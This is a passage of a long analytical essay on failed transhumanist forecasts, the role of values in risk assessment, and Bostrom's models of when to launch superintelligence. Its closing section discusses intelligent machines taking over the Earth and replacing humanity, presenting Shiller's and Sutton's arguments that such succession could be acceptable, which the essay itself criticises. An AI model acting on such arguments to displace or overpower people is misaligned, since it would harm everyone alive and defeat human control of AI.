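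So the argument depends on the number that the "if and then" pattern hides. Kurzweil's record on lifespan is a reason not to take that number from enthusiasts, and the record on AI is a reason not to take it from sceptics either. In 2007 Nordmann's examples of speculative conditionals included the idea that growing machine agency would require changes to criminal law. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and lawyers do have to consider who is responsible when the agents cause harm. Work on that question looked premature in 2007 but would have been useful preparation. Another of his examples, an age of abundance brought by molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, still looks as remote as he suggested.

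### Failed prophecies and failed forecasts

Those who regard transhumanism as religious hope might expect its followers to cling to it more tightly when forecasts fail. This expectation owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter of a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. According to the book, when neither the saucers nor the flood came, the believers decided that their goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood, and they began seeking converts as they never had before. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their actions.

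In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses newly opened archives to challenge that account, arguing that the group had sought converts well before the date. One leading member, the physician Charles Laughead, had sent two press releases and lost his job for trying to convert student patients. After the failure, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved. The researchers had also interfered. They and their paid observers had joined the group by posing as believers, and Riecken, who acted as a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

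Other studies mostly support Kelly's view that failed predictions weaken a movement's recruitment. Researchers found no surge of recruitment in a Pentecostal group whose predicted disaster did not arrive, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that they recruited less after failed predictions. Scholars still disagree about how often groups survive such failures. J. Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson concluded that many do, but Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that fell apart. He argues that of five groups Melton listed as survivors, two had disintegrated at once and another had lost many members.

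Neither version of the story fits transhumanists closely. Martin's followers had staked everything on one night, whereas transhumanists have made many forecasts with different dates, and most never treated any single one as decisive. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, but its board said that its mission was essentially complete. The nearest parallel may be with some of Martin's followers who stopped believing in the flood but stayed in the wider world of flying saucers and New Age belief that they had come from. Transhumanists can likewise give up a forecast date and keep the outlook behind it.

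The transhumanist Eliezer Yudkowsky used Festinger's *When Prophecy Fails* in an essay about how a group can become more extreme after a setback because its doubters leave first. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of Kelly's findings, a participant pointed out that the essay might now need revising.

### What transhumanists changed

After his lifespan forecast failed, Kurzweil mostly changed his dates and kept extrapolating exponential trends in much the same way, which suggests that he learned little from the failure. In their collection of predictions, Armstrong and Sotala found no tendency for futurists to place the great breakthrough just before their own expected deaths. Some critics have suspected futurists of choosing such dates to suit themselves, but that charge rests on a smaller and poor list of predictions.

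Others became less willing to give dates. By 1998 Max More was refusing to say when a major advance in life extension would come. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson 1998) quotes his explanation that it depended on breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict accurately. More was responding to a newspaper article in which a gerontologist complained that longevity enthusiasts were harming research with "outrageous statements that have no basis in fact". Drexler has also largely stopped attaching dates to technologies and now concentrates on which ones are possible. This is more honest than giving precise dates without good grounds, but it makes the claims harder to test.

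A better response is to keep forecasting and invite scrutiny. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Max More, collected estimates from 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival. A survey like this shows how much forecasters disagree, which one person's timetable can't. But people who have made careers in biostasis are likely to be more hopeful about it than other scientists, so including outsiders would make the survey more informative. The volunteers who marked so many of Kurzweil's predictions false came largely from LessWrong, so at least part of the movement has been willing to judge its own forecasters harshly.

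Transhumanism's aims have hardly changed since the 1990s, despite repeated failed forecasts. Missed dates give transhumanists reason to revise their forecasts but not their aims. Someone who expected in 1995 that ageing would be cured by 2026 now has good reason to save for an ordinary old age and to distrust the next timetable, but can want the extra years just as much.

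## Whether any risk analysis can be free of values

Researchers cannot wait for human extinction to find out whether warnings about it were right, so they have to judge the risk on incomplete evidence. Philosophers of science disagree about whether anyone can do that without relying on moral or political values.

According to the value-free ideal, those values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis. The ideal still lets values influence which questions scientists study, how they treat human subjects and what society does with the results. Its main political attraction is that it stops a few experts from setting everyone else's goals. Most specialists now reject the ideal, according to the philosopher Matthew Brown, though the question is not completely settled.

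### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought the usual objections to the ideal were too weak. Scientists choose their problems and have personal biases, but defenders can answer that the choice comes before the science and that good scientists try to keep their biases out. He argued that values enter the reasoning itself:

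1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work as scientists.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner argued that we need much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the problem in those terms.

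Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used Rudner's reasoning against Rudner's own first premise. If a batch of polio vaccine is very probably free of active virus, that probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the hypothesis cannot serve both. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user decide what to do.

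Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the serious difficulties for his view. His answer works better for private belief than for published advice. People can be fairly confident of something without settling on a number, but an adviser has to decide when an estimate is good enough to publish. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends Rudner's conclusion by distinguishing private decisions from public ones.

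### How likely a danger must be before people act

Jeffrey assumed that a rational person chooses the option with the best expected result. This rule gives a formula for how probable a danger must be to justify action. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from missing a real danger.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
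| Act | 0 | *F* |
| Do nothing | *M* | 0 |

Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a government is considering a ban on a line of research. If a needless ban would do 1 unit of harm and failing to prevent a disaster would do 99, the government should impose the ban when the probability of disaster exceeds 1%. Now suppose an adviser also counts the loss of posthuman futures, which raises the harm of a disaster to 999,999 units. The threshold falls to one in a million. If the adviser and someone who uses the lower figure both estimate the risk at one in 10,000 from the same evidence, the adviser will favour the ban and the other person will oppose it.

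The formula assumes that the ban would prevent the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the 1% threshold would rise to about 2%. A transhumanist might also raise *F*, because a permanent ban could prevent a posthuman future. If *F* and *M* were both 999,999, the threshold would be 50%. Transhumanist values can therefore make people more or less willing to stop a dangerous technology.

So far this is consistent with Jeffrey's view, because values change the threshold but not the probability. But a threshold of one in a million is useful only if researchers can tell whether a risk is above or below it. For an unprecedented disaster, a reasonable change of assumptions could move an estimate from one in ten million to one in 100,000, and the choice of assumptions would then decide which side of the threshold the risk falls on.

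### Douglas on data and models

Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists need values well before they have a probability to report. They can make mistakes when they choose a method, classify their data or select a model, and the people who use the final number may never learn about those choices.

Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxins, a family of industrial pollutants, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers for the original study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and again in 1990 for the paper industry. The three examinations produced different tumour counts from the same slides. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

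Classifying every borderline growth as cancer risks needless regulation, while classifying them all as harmless risks leaving people exposed to a poison. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally keep these concerns from influencing their classifications, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them.

The scientists also had to choose a model. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours. This might mean small doses are safe, but with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred animals. Some toxicologists therefore assumed the risk shrinks with the dose without ever reaching zero. US regulators at the time accepted a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million from chemicals that damage DNA. No study of 50 rats could measure a risk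 that small, so any estimate of it had to come largely from the model.

The different tumour counts do not prove that values influenced the pathologists, who may have seen the slides differently. Douglas's claim is about what scientists ought to do. She argues that they should consider the foreseeable results of their mistakes when the evidence leaves them a choice, because they are responsible for those results, as other people are for theirs.

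Douglas also argues that values can affect how much evidence a scientist requires but are not evidence themselves. On this view, a transhumanist may want stronger proof that a technology is safe because so much could be lost, but should not infer from the size of the loss that disaster is more likely.

### Betz on hedged findings

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, agrees that a plain verdict on uncertain evidence requires a judgement about errors, but denies that scientists have to give such a verdict. They could report the range of tumour counts, calculate the risk under both models, and show how the result changes with the standard of proof. If doubts remain, they can weaken the finding until it is as certain as the statement that coal burns. Betz's example of this approach is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tells its authors to give a full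 probability distribution where the evidence supports one, a range or an order of magnitude where it does not, and, in the worst case, only a statement that scientists understand the process poorly.

Douglas had already objected that a statement of uncertainty can also be mistaken, and that scientists need values to decide whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening the statement until any doubt about it is no more relevant to a decision than doubt about whether the earth is a disc.

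Avoiding error can leave a finding too weak to use. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), Hicks, Magnus and Wright point out that reliability and informativeness conflict, because the safest way to avoid error is to say very little. They were answering MacGillivray, who defended value-neutral risk assessment in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019) and recommended using several models and formal methods for analysing uncertainty. They reply that analysts still have to choose which models to include and how many, and cannot make every such choice by formula.

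This problem is especially serious for existential risk. A researcher could say with great confidence that scientists cannot rule out human extinction from artificial intelligence, but a government couldn't use that to decide whether to spend a million dollars or a trillion on prevention. To be more helpful, the researcher must give a narrower range, which is more likely to exclude the truth. Betz's method can still remove many unnecessary value judgements. He accepts that scientists may lack the time or money to follow it fully, and he regards value-freedom as an ideal to approach.

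### The Red Book

The US government faced the same dispute in practice. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually known as the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment, in which scientists estimate how much harm a hazard may do, from risk management, in which officials weigh that estimate against costs, laws and public concerns. This distinction is close to Jeffrey's division of labour. The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management conceptually distinct, though it did not recommend putting them in separate organisations.

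An episode from the early 1980s shows why the distinction appealed to people. In *Toward a more objective understanding of the evidence of carcinogenic risk*, Mayo (1988) describes how new EPA staff revised an assessment of formaldehyde after the Reagan administration took office. They deleted the highest risk estimates, played down studies in which rats had developed cancer, and emphasised studies of people that had found no link. A rule against political interference could have prevented the deletions, but it would have helped less in deciding how much weight to give the rat studies, a question on which honest scientists could disagree.

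Critics argue that risk assessment was never value-free. Douglas argued this in her doctoral thesis, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), using several kinds of dioxin research. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) describes the separation of risk assessment from risk management as a façade that scientists and policymakers maintain by pretending that only risk managers need to think about consequences. It adds that someone can nearly always make a reasonable technical case for a different method or more data, so companies with enough money can usually find an expert to make it.

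This criticism applies better to some uses of the Red Book than to the book itself. The committee recognised that assessors must sometimes choose between assumptions without enough evidence to settle the choice. It called such choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that agencies write guidelines for them. Guidelines adopted in advance still reflect values, but they make it harder to change an assumption to get a convenient answer.

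### The stages of a study of existential risk

If a government asked researchers which dangers could destroy humanity this century and what to do about them, the researchers would have to make value judgements at five stages.

A team analysing risk must decide what counts as destruction. It could count deaths, as forecasters have done, or include the loss of humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp point out that the broader definitions do not specify how severe the loss must be, or how likely it must be to last. Even a team that counts only deaths has judged that, for this purpose, deaths matter more than lost freedom.

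**Choice of hazards.** A team that cares mainly about extinction will look for hazards that could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp argue that this favours hazards with a dramatic story, such as AI, over climate change, for which there is much more data. They would instead ask how much each hazard adds to the overall danger, given how exposed and vulnerable societies are. The team's values affect how much attention it pays to disasters that would leave survivors, but it might also choose AI because of a factual belief that AI is more likely to kill everyone.

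Some scenarios will have neither data to support them nor a refutation. Whether a team includes these scenarios will depend on whether it fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm. Cremer and Kemp suggest a minimum standard of plausibility to keep out fanciful risks, but the team would have to decide how strict to make it.

Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. Their median estimate is 1%, but their mean is about 7%. Analysts combining these estimates may have statistical reasons for preferring one. If those reasons don't settle the choice, they have to consider whether it would be worse to overestimate the risk or underestimate it. If they also combine different harms into one score, they must decide how to compare deaths with lost liberty, and people alive now with future people.

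Before recommending a policy, the team has to compare the danger with the expense and harm of preventing it. Cremer and Kemp warn that fear of nuclear war helped to justify greater government secrecy and giving one person, the US president, the power to launch a nuclear attack. They also cite a study in which natural disasters killed more people where executives had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. That correlation is weak evidence that the powers caused deaths, since governments may adopt them where they expect to cope badly. Even with stronger evidence, the team would still have to decide how much liberty to give up for how much safety.

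### Needing some values and needing transhumanist ones

If Rudner's argument is sound, people who accept a hypothesis need some view about how bad their mistakes would be. That view doesn't have to be transhumanist. A mother who wants her children to survive has one. The table shows how the team could make each choice with and without transhumanist values.

| Stage | Without transhumanist values | With transhumanist values |
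|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Count deaths among ordinary human beings | Include a permanent end to human enhancement |
| Hazards | Study whatever could kill most people | Add anything that could halt technological progress for good |
| Thin evidence | Take weak warnings seriously because billions could die | Take even weaker ones seriously because posthuman futures could be lost |
| Aggregation | Give equal weight to every person now alive | Add the value of possible posthuman lives |
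| Recommendation | Accept a permanent ban if the technology is too dangerous | Count the ban itself as a possible catastrophe |

A very low threshold for action does not require transhumanism either. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an answer to something like Rudner's question about the Manhattan Project. She reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped work if the chance of an explosion destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. The figure may be garbled, because the project's physicists had calculated that such a reaction was practically impossible. But under the threshold formula, it would mean that destroying the earth was about 333,000 times as bad as abandoning the bomb needlessly, which people can easily believe without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

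Critics of existential-risk research therefore cannot use Rudner or Douglas to show that the field depends on transhumanism. Transhumanists also cannot defend their own assumptions by pointing out that everyone has values, because an analyst who needs some values can still choose bad or unusual ones. Even if Betz were right that findings can be value-free, transhumanist values could still determine what researchers recommend.

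Cremer and Kemp accept that "risk analysis will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden," though they think precise definitions and openly stated assumptions can make it more objective. They object to the particular values that have dominated the field.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to state the values openly. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make and could have made. Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers discount a study whose values they reject. But researchers may not notice all their own assumptions. Even readers who learn that a study counted posthuman lives won't know what it would have found if it had left them out.

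Repeating the analysis under rival values would show how its conclusions depend on them. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that advisers treat social values as separate premises, which they need not endorse, and work out a set of policies for each of several goals. In the research-ban example, the advisers could report that the ban is justified above a 1% risk on one set of values and above a one-in-a-million risk on the other. Betz would count that as value-free, because the advisers say only what follows from each set. He notes that Douglas also favours such conditional statements, so they disagree more about principle than about practice.

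This remedy also shows when a dispute about values doesn't matter. If the risk is 5%, both sets of values support the ban. But even three options at each of the five stages would produce 243 versions of the study, so someone has to choose which to run. Combining the versions into one answer would also bring back the original problem. Cremer and Kemp observe that methods for averaging moral theories tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh the others when the assumed future population is very large. The results are more useful if the team keeps them separate.

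Even after an open and repeated analysis, a government must decide which values to act on. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on proposals to reduce risk before governments adopt them. They argue that this is fairer, because those citizens would bear the risks, and that diverse groups make better judgements. To support the second claim, they cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. The result depends on special assumptions about the problem and the group, so it only modestly supports citizens' assemblies. Cremer and Kemp also cite assemblies on climate change that recommended wide-ranging reforms, which is better evidence that ordinary people can take a distant danger seriously.

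The National Research Council's 1996 report *Understanding Risk* moved in this direction by combining expert analysis with public deliberation. According to Hicks and colleagues, Douglas noticed that the report did not discuss how much evidence is enough, the choice that concerned Rudner. MacGillivray objects that such deliberation usually covers how to frame a problem and leaves the technical inferences to experts. Hicks and colleagues reply that deliberation can extend to those inferences, and mention a case in which Douglas found that it had.

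Deliberation is harder to organise for existential risk than for a local pollutant, because the danger affects everyone but no elected body represents the whole world, and future generations cannot take part. Citizens can say whether they would rather risk a needless ban or a missed disaster, but they can no more settle a factual question by voting than pathologists can. An assembly would therefore do best to start with an analysis that experts had repeated under rival values, so that its members could spend their time on the disagreements that would change the decision.

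## How a change of values changes a judgement of risk

In two papers, Nick Bostrom has done nearly the same analysis under different values. In 2003 he considered everyone who could ever live and concluded that humanity should put safety far ahead of speed. In 2026 he considered only people now alive and found that they would often gain from building superintelligence soon, even at a high risk of extinction.

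### Counting everyone who could ever live

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with the potential lives lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling it would lose roughly 10¹⁴ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if the stars powered computers that ran human minds.

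Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. If the galaxies stay usable for more than a billion years, cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth more than 10 million years of delay. Nobody is proposing to wait that long, so a total utilitarian should accept almost any realistic delay that makes success more likely.

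The number of lives per second makes no difference to this comparison, because it multiplies both sides. The result depends more on how long civilisation would last. If it lasted only a million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth 10,000 years of delay, which is still far longer than anyone proposes to wait.

The argument has influenced debates about AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies it as the intellectual foundation for treating AI differently from other policy questions. People who reject the argument usually object to counting possible people at all. If 10²³ of them count, the number of people now alive is negligible by comparison.

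Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone who counted only existing people would have more reason to want technology to develop quickly, since those people have to live long enough to benefit from it.

### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the implications of that person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine everyone now alive will die too. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, where the operation might kill the patient at once but refusing it is also dangerous.

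His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let *p* be the probability that launching kills everyone immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

The 40 is roughly how many more years the average living person can expect to live. The 1,400 is how many they could expect if superintelligence developed treatments that kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Solving for *p* gives a break-even risk of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

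The result depends heavily on what success would bring. The table shows what the same formula gives in other cases, including some in which life also gets better. Bostrom gives the first four figures, and the last two follow from his formula.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Quality of life | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Same as now | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 98.6% |
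| 60 years | Same as now | 33.3% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 66.7% |
| 40 years | Same as now | 0% |
| 40 years | Twice as good | 50% |

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption about medicine, and the failed forecasts of radical life extension are a reason to doubt it. If a safe superintelligence had only a 10% chance of delivering those years and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, it would be worth 176 years on average, and the break-even risk would fall to 77%. With a 1% chance, the break-even risk would be about 25%.

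The break-even risk also depends on who gets the treatment. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk would be around 1 in 80,000.

The model also assumes that people want the extra years. Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that life beyond about 70 adds little value, and accepts that it would justify a much longer wait. He replies that people who hold it are probably thinking of old age as it is now, with illness and loneliness. That may be true of many of the Americans who told Pew they would not want to live to 120. But anyone who still felt that way about healthy years would have much less reason to take the risk.

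Someone who hopes for trillions of posthuman lives in the far future therefore has a reason to be extremely careful, while someone who hopes to become posthuman personally has a reason to hurry.

### Choosing when to launch

People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. If it is worth waiting at all, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

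(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Under the formula, the best wait is eight months, which brings the risk at launch down to about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by almost two percentage points, but in that year about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have survived the launch. If the risk started at 50%, the best wait would be 9.4 years, and the risk at launch would again be about 19%.

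Very fast and very slow progress both favour an earlier launch. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. The waits are longest when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

Bostrom then adds three complications: people may care less about later years, life may improve after a successful launch, and each extra year may be worth less to someone who already expects many. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching if the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row also includes the changes from the rows above it.

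| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting has a large effect on the simple choice between now and never. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 44%. Even an endless life would raise it only to about 45%. The 97% figure therefore holds only if people care as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year.

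People now alive also have different interests. In the basic model, someone with five years left would do best to launch at a risk of up to 65%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom's last models assume that safety research will go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In his example, the risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. If people could also speed up its development,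 it would be better to reach AGI immediately and then pause for the same time. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice to hurry towards AGI depends partly on an early burst of safety progress, which is a guess. Hurrying is also much less attractive if nobody can pause at the end. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, but he thinks any lead is only a few months. A pause of over a year would therefore need cooperation between rivals. He warns that an enforced pause could push research into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

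Better medicine would weaken the case for haste. If a treatment that didn't depend on superintelligence cut death rates to the 1,400-year level as soon as AGI became available, the best pause in the same scenario would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. Commenters complained that Bostrom examines the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a treatment is. The criticism is fair, because the whole case for haste depends on people having no other way to avoid an early death.

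### One danger, two answers

For the 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best length of time to wait depends heavily on the choice of values. If only people now alive count, the best wait is eight months. If everyone who could live in the next billion years counts, and each year of delay loses one of those years, the best wait is about 160 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about one in a hundred million.

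That calculation assumes nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would end them, the best wait would be about 29 years and the remaining risk would be just under 1%. As with the threshold for banning dangerous research, people who agree about the probability can still disagree about what to do.

Many people care about both themselves and future generations, and even a fairly small concern for future people removes much of the reason to hurry. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used the same example to calculate the effect of people now alive giving up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those who come later. The wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Those making the sacrifice could still expect to live for about 1,000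 years.

It is harder to say how strong that concern is in practice. One commenter pointed out that governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today and often leave debts to later generations. Both are right, but spending is a poor guide to what people think about extinction. A government can neglect the roads people will need next century and still care whether humanity survives.

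### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's decision to leave future generations for later work "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that readers will take Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing, and that Bostrom can answer objections by saying he was only exploring one view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which questions they study first, especially when the answers might influence people who are building the technology.

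Bostrom has said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal side, but left this out to keep the paper short and said he might never do it. The paper states that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

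This defends the research well, but the presentation less well. In the paper's conclusion, Bostrom states that surgery is the appropriate comparison, but doesn't repeat that this holds only if future generations are left out. When a commenter said that such assumptions belonged up front, Bostrom pointed to the title, whose second half is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". But the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution left that half out of the heading of its post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), though the post quoted the abstract, which names the person-affecting view.

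Häggström also objects that the models measure how long and how well people live, but largely ignore what they want. He suspects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and finds it shocking that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

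Bostrom had answered a similar complaint on LessWrong. He wrote that in the surgery comparison the patient presumably makes the final decision, and an analysis of the trade-offs can help them make it. That is true of a single patient, but developers who launch superintelligence decide for everyone at once, including people who would have refused, so the comparison leaves out the hardest part of the decision.

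Several commenters took the simple model to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. Bostrom denied this, saying that the model shows only that launching AI raises life expectancy when the risk is below that level. He had included it because some opponents of AI had suggested otherwise. At a 97% risk, people would live for another 42 years on average, slightly more than the present 40, but that average combines a 3% chance of 1,400 more years with a 97% chance of immediate death. Bostrom notes in the paper that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

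Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets *p* stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would score the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter who noticed this expected most people to find the certain killing horrifying. For anyone who cares about future generations, the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

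Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology go ahead, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on values that the simple model leaves out.

The models also assume that death is the worst outcome. One commenter worried that powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Under that assumption, launching the superintelligence would count as a success if it kept the servants alive for 1,400 years. Adding a negative value for lives worse than death would lower the break-even risk, though nobody knows by how much.

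### Flourishing machines in place of people

Another change of values is about which kinds of beings matter morally. Suppose intelligent machines take over the Earth and the last humans die. The machines are conscious, enjoy their lives and spread to other stars.

| What matters | How bad the outcome is |
|---|---|
| The survival of *Homo sapiens* | A total loss |
| The interests of people now alive | Terrible if the machines killed them; perhaps not bad if they lived out long, happy lives |
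| The future of intelligent life that began on Earth | Perhaps no catastrophe, and possibly very good |

Bostrom's two papers could lead to opposite judgements of this case. In 2026 he defined the risk as the probability that AI causes human extinction, so the outcome would count as a complete failure however happy the machines were. But in his larger 2003 estimate, most of the potential lives belonged to minds running on computers. If the machines' lives were as good as those, they could supply nearly all the value he wanted humanity to protect. His definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, so the machines' takeover would not necessarily count as an existential catastrophe.

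A few people defend replacement outright. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that we have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so at comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves. He concludes that if we could design artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction and leave them the planet's resources. The limit on sacrifice seems to rule out killing people, so the change would have to be gradual, for example through people having no more children.

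Shiller's argument is strongest for those who think only the quality and number of lives matter. It is weaker for people who want their own families, languages and traditions to continue, because happier strangers would not replace their grandchildren. The argument also assumes that humans would have to disappear to make room for their successors.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, takes a more fatalistic view. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody controls humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He concluded that AI or enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He said people can choose whether to be proud of these successors as their offspring or horrified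 by them.

The first part is a forecast that could be wrong. Countries have sometimes restrained dangerous technologies, and intelligent people do not always hold power over less intelligent ones. Even if the forecast is right, succession would not necessarily be good. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them, but few would be proud of children who pushed them aside.

Häggström says that Bostrom has not joined those who favour replacing humanity. In 2003 Bostrom rejected replacing people against their will. He wrote that ideally everyone should have the opportunity to become posthuman, and machines that displaced humanity would take that choice away. Even if a machine takeover that killed eight billion people did not meet the definition of an existential catastrophe, it would still be a monstrous wrong.

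The machines might also not be conscious, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. If they only behaved as though they were conscious, then on any view that values experience, everything of value on Earth might be gone. A strict total utilitarian might take the chance anyway. Bostrom's estimate for computer minds is 10¹⁵ times his estimate for biological people, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the machines were conscious would give them the higher expected value.

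Many people will see that as a reason to distrust the multiplication. The comparison also leaves out futures in which people and machines share the available space. With 10¹³ stars in the supercluster, the machines would lose almost nothing by leaving one to humanity.
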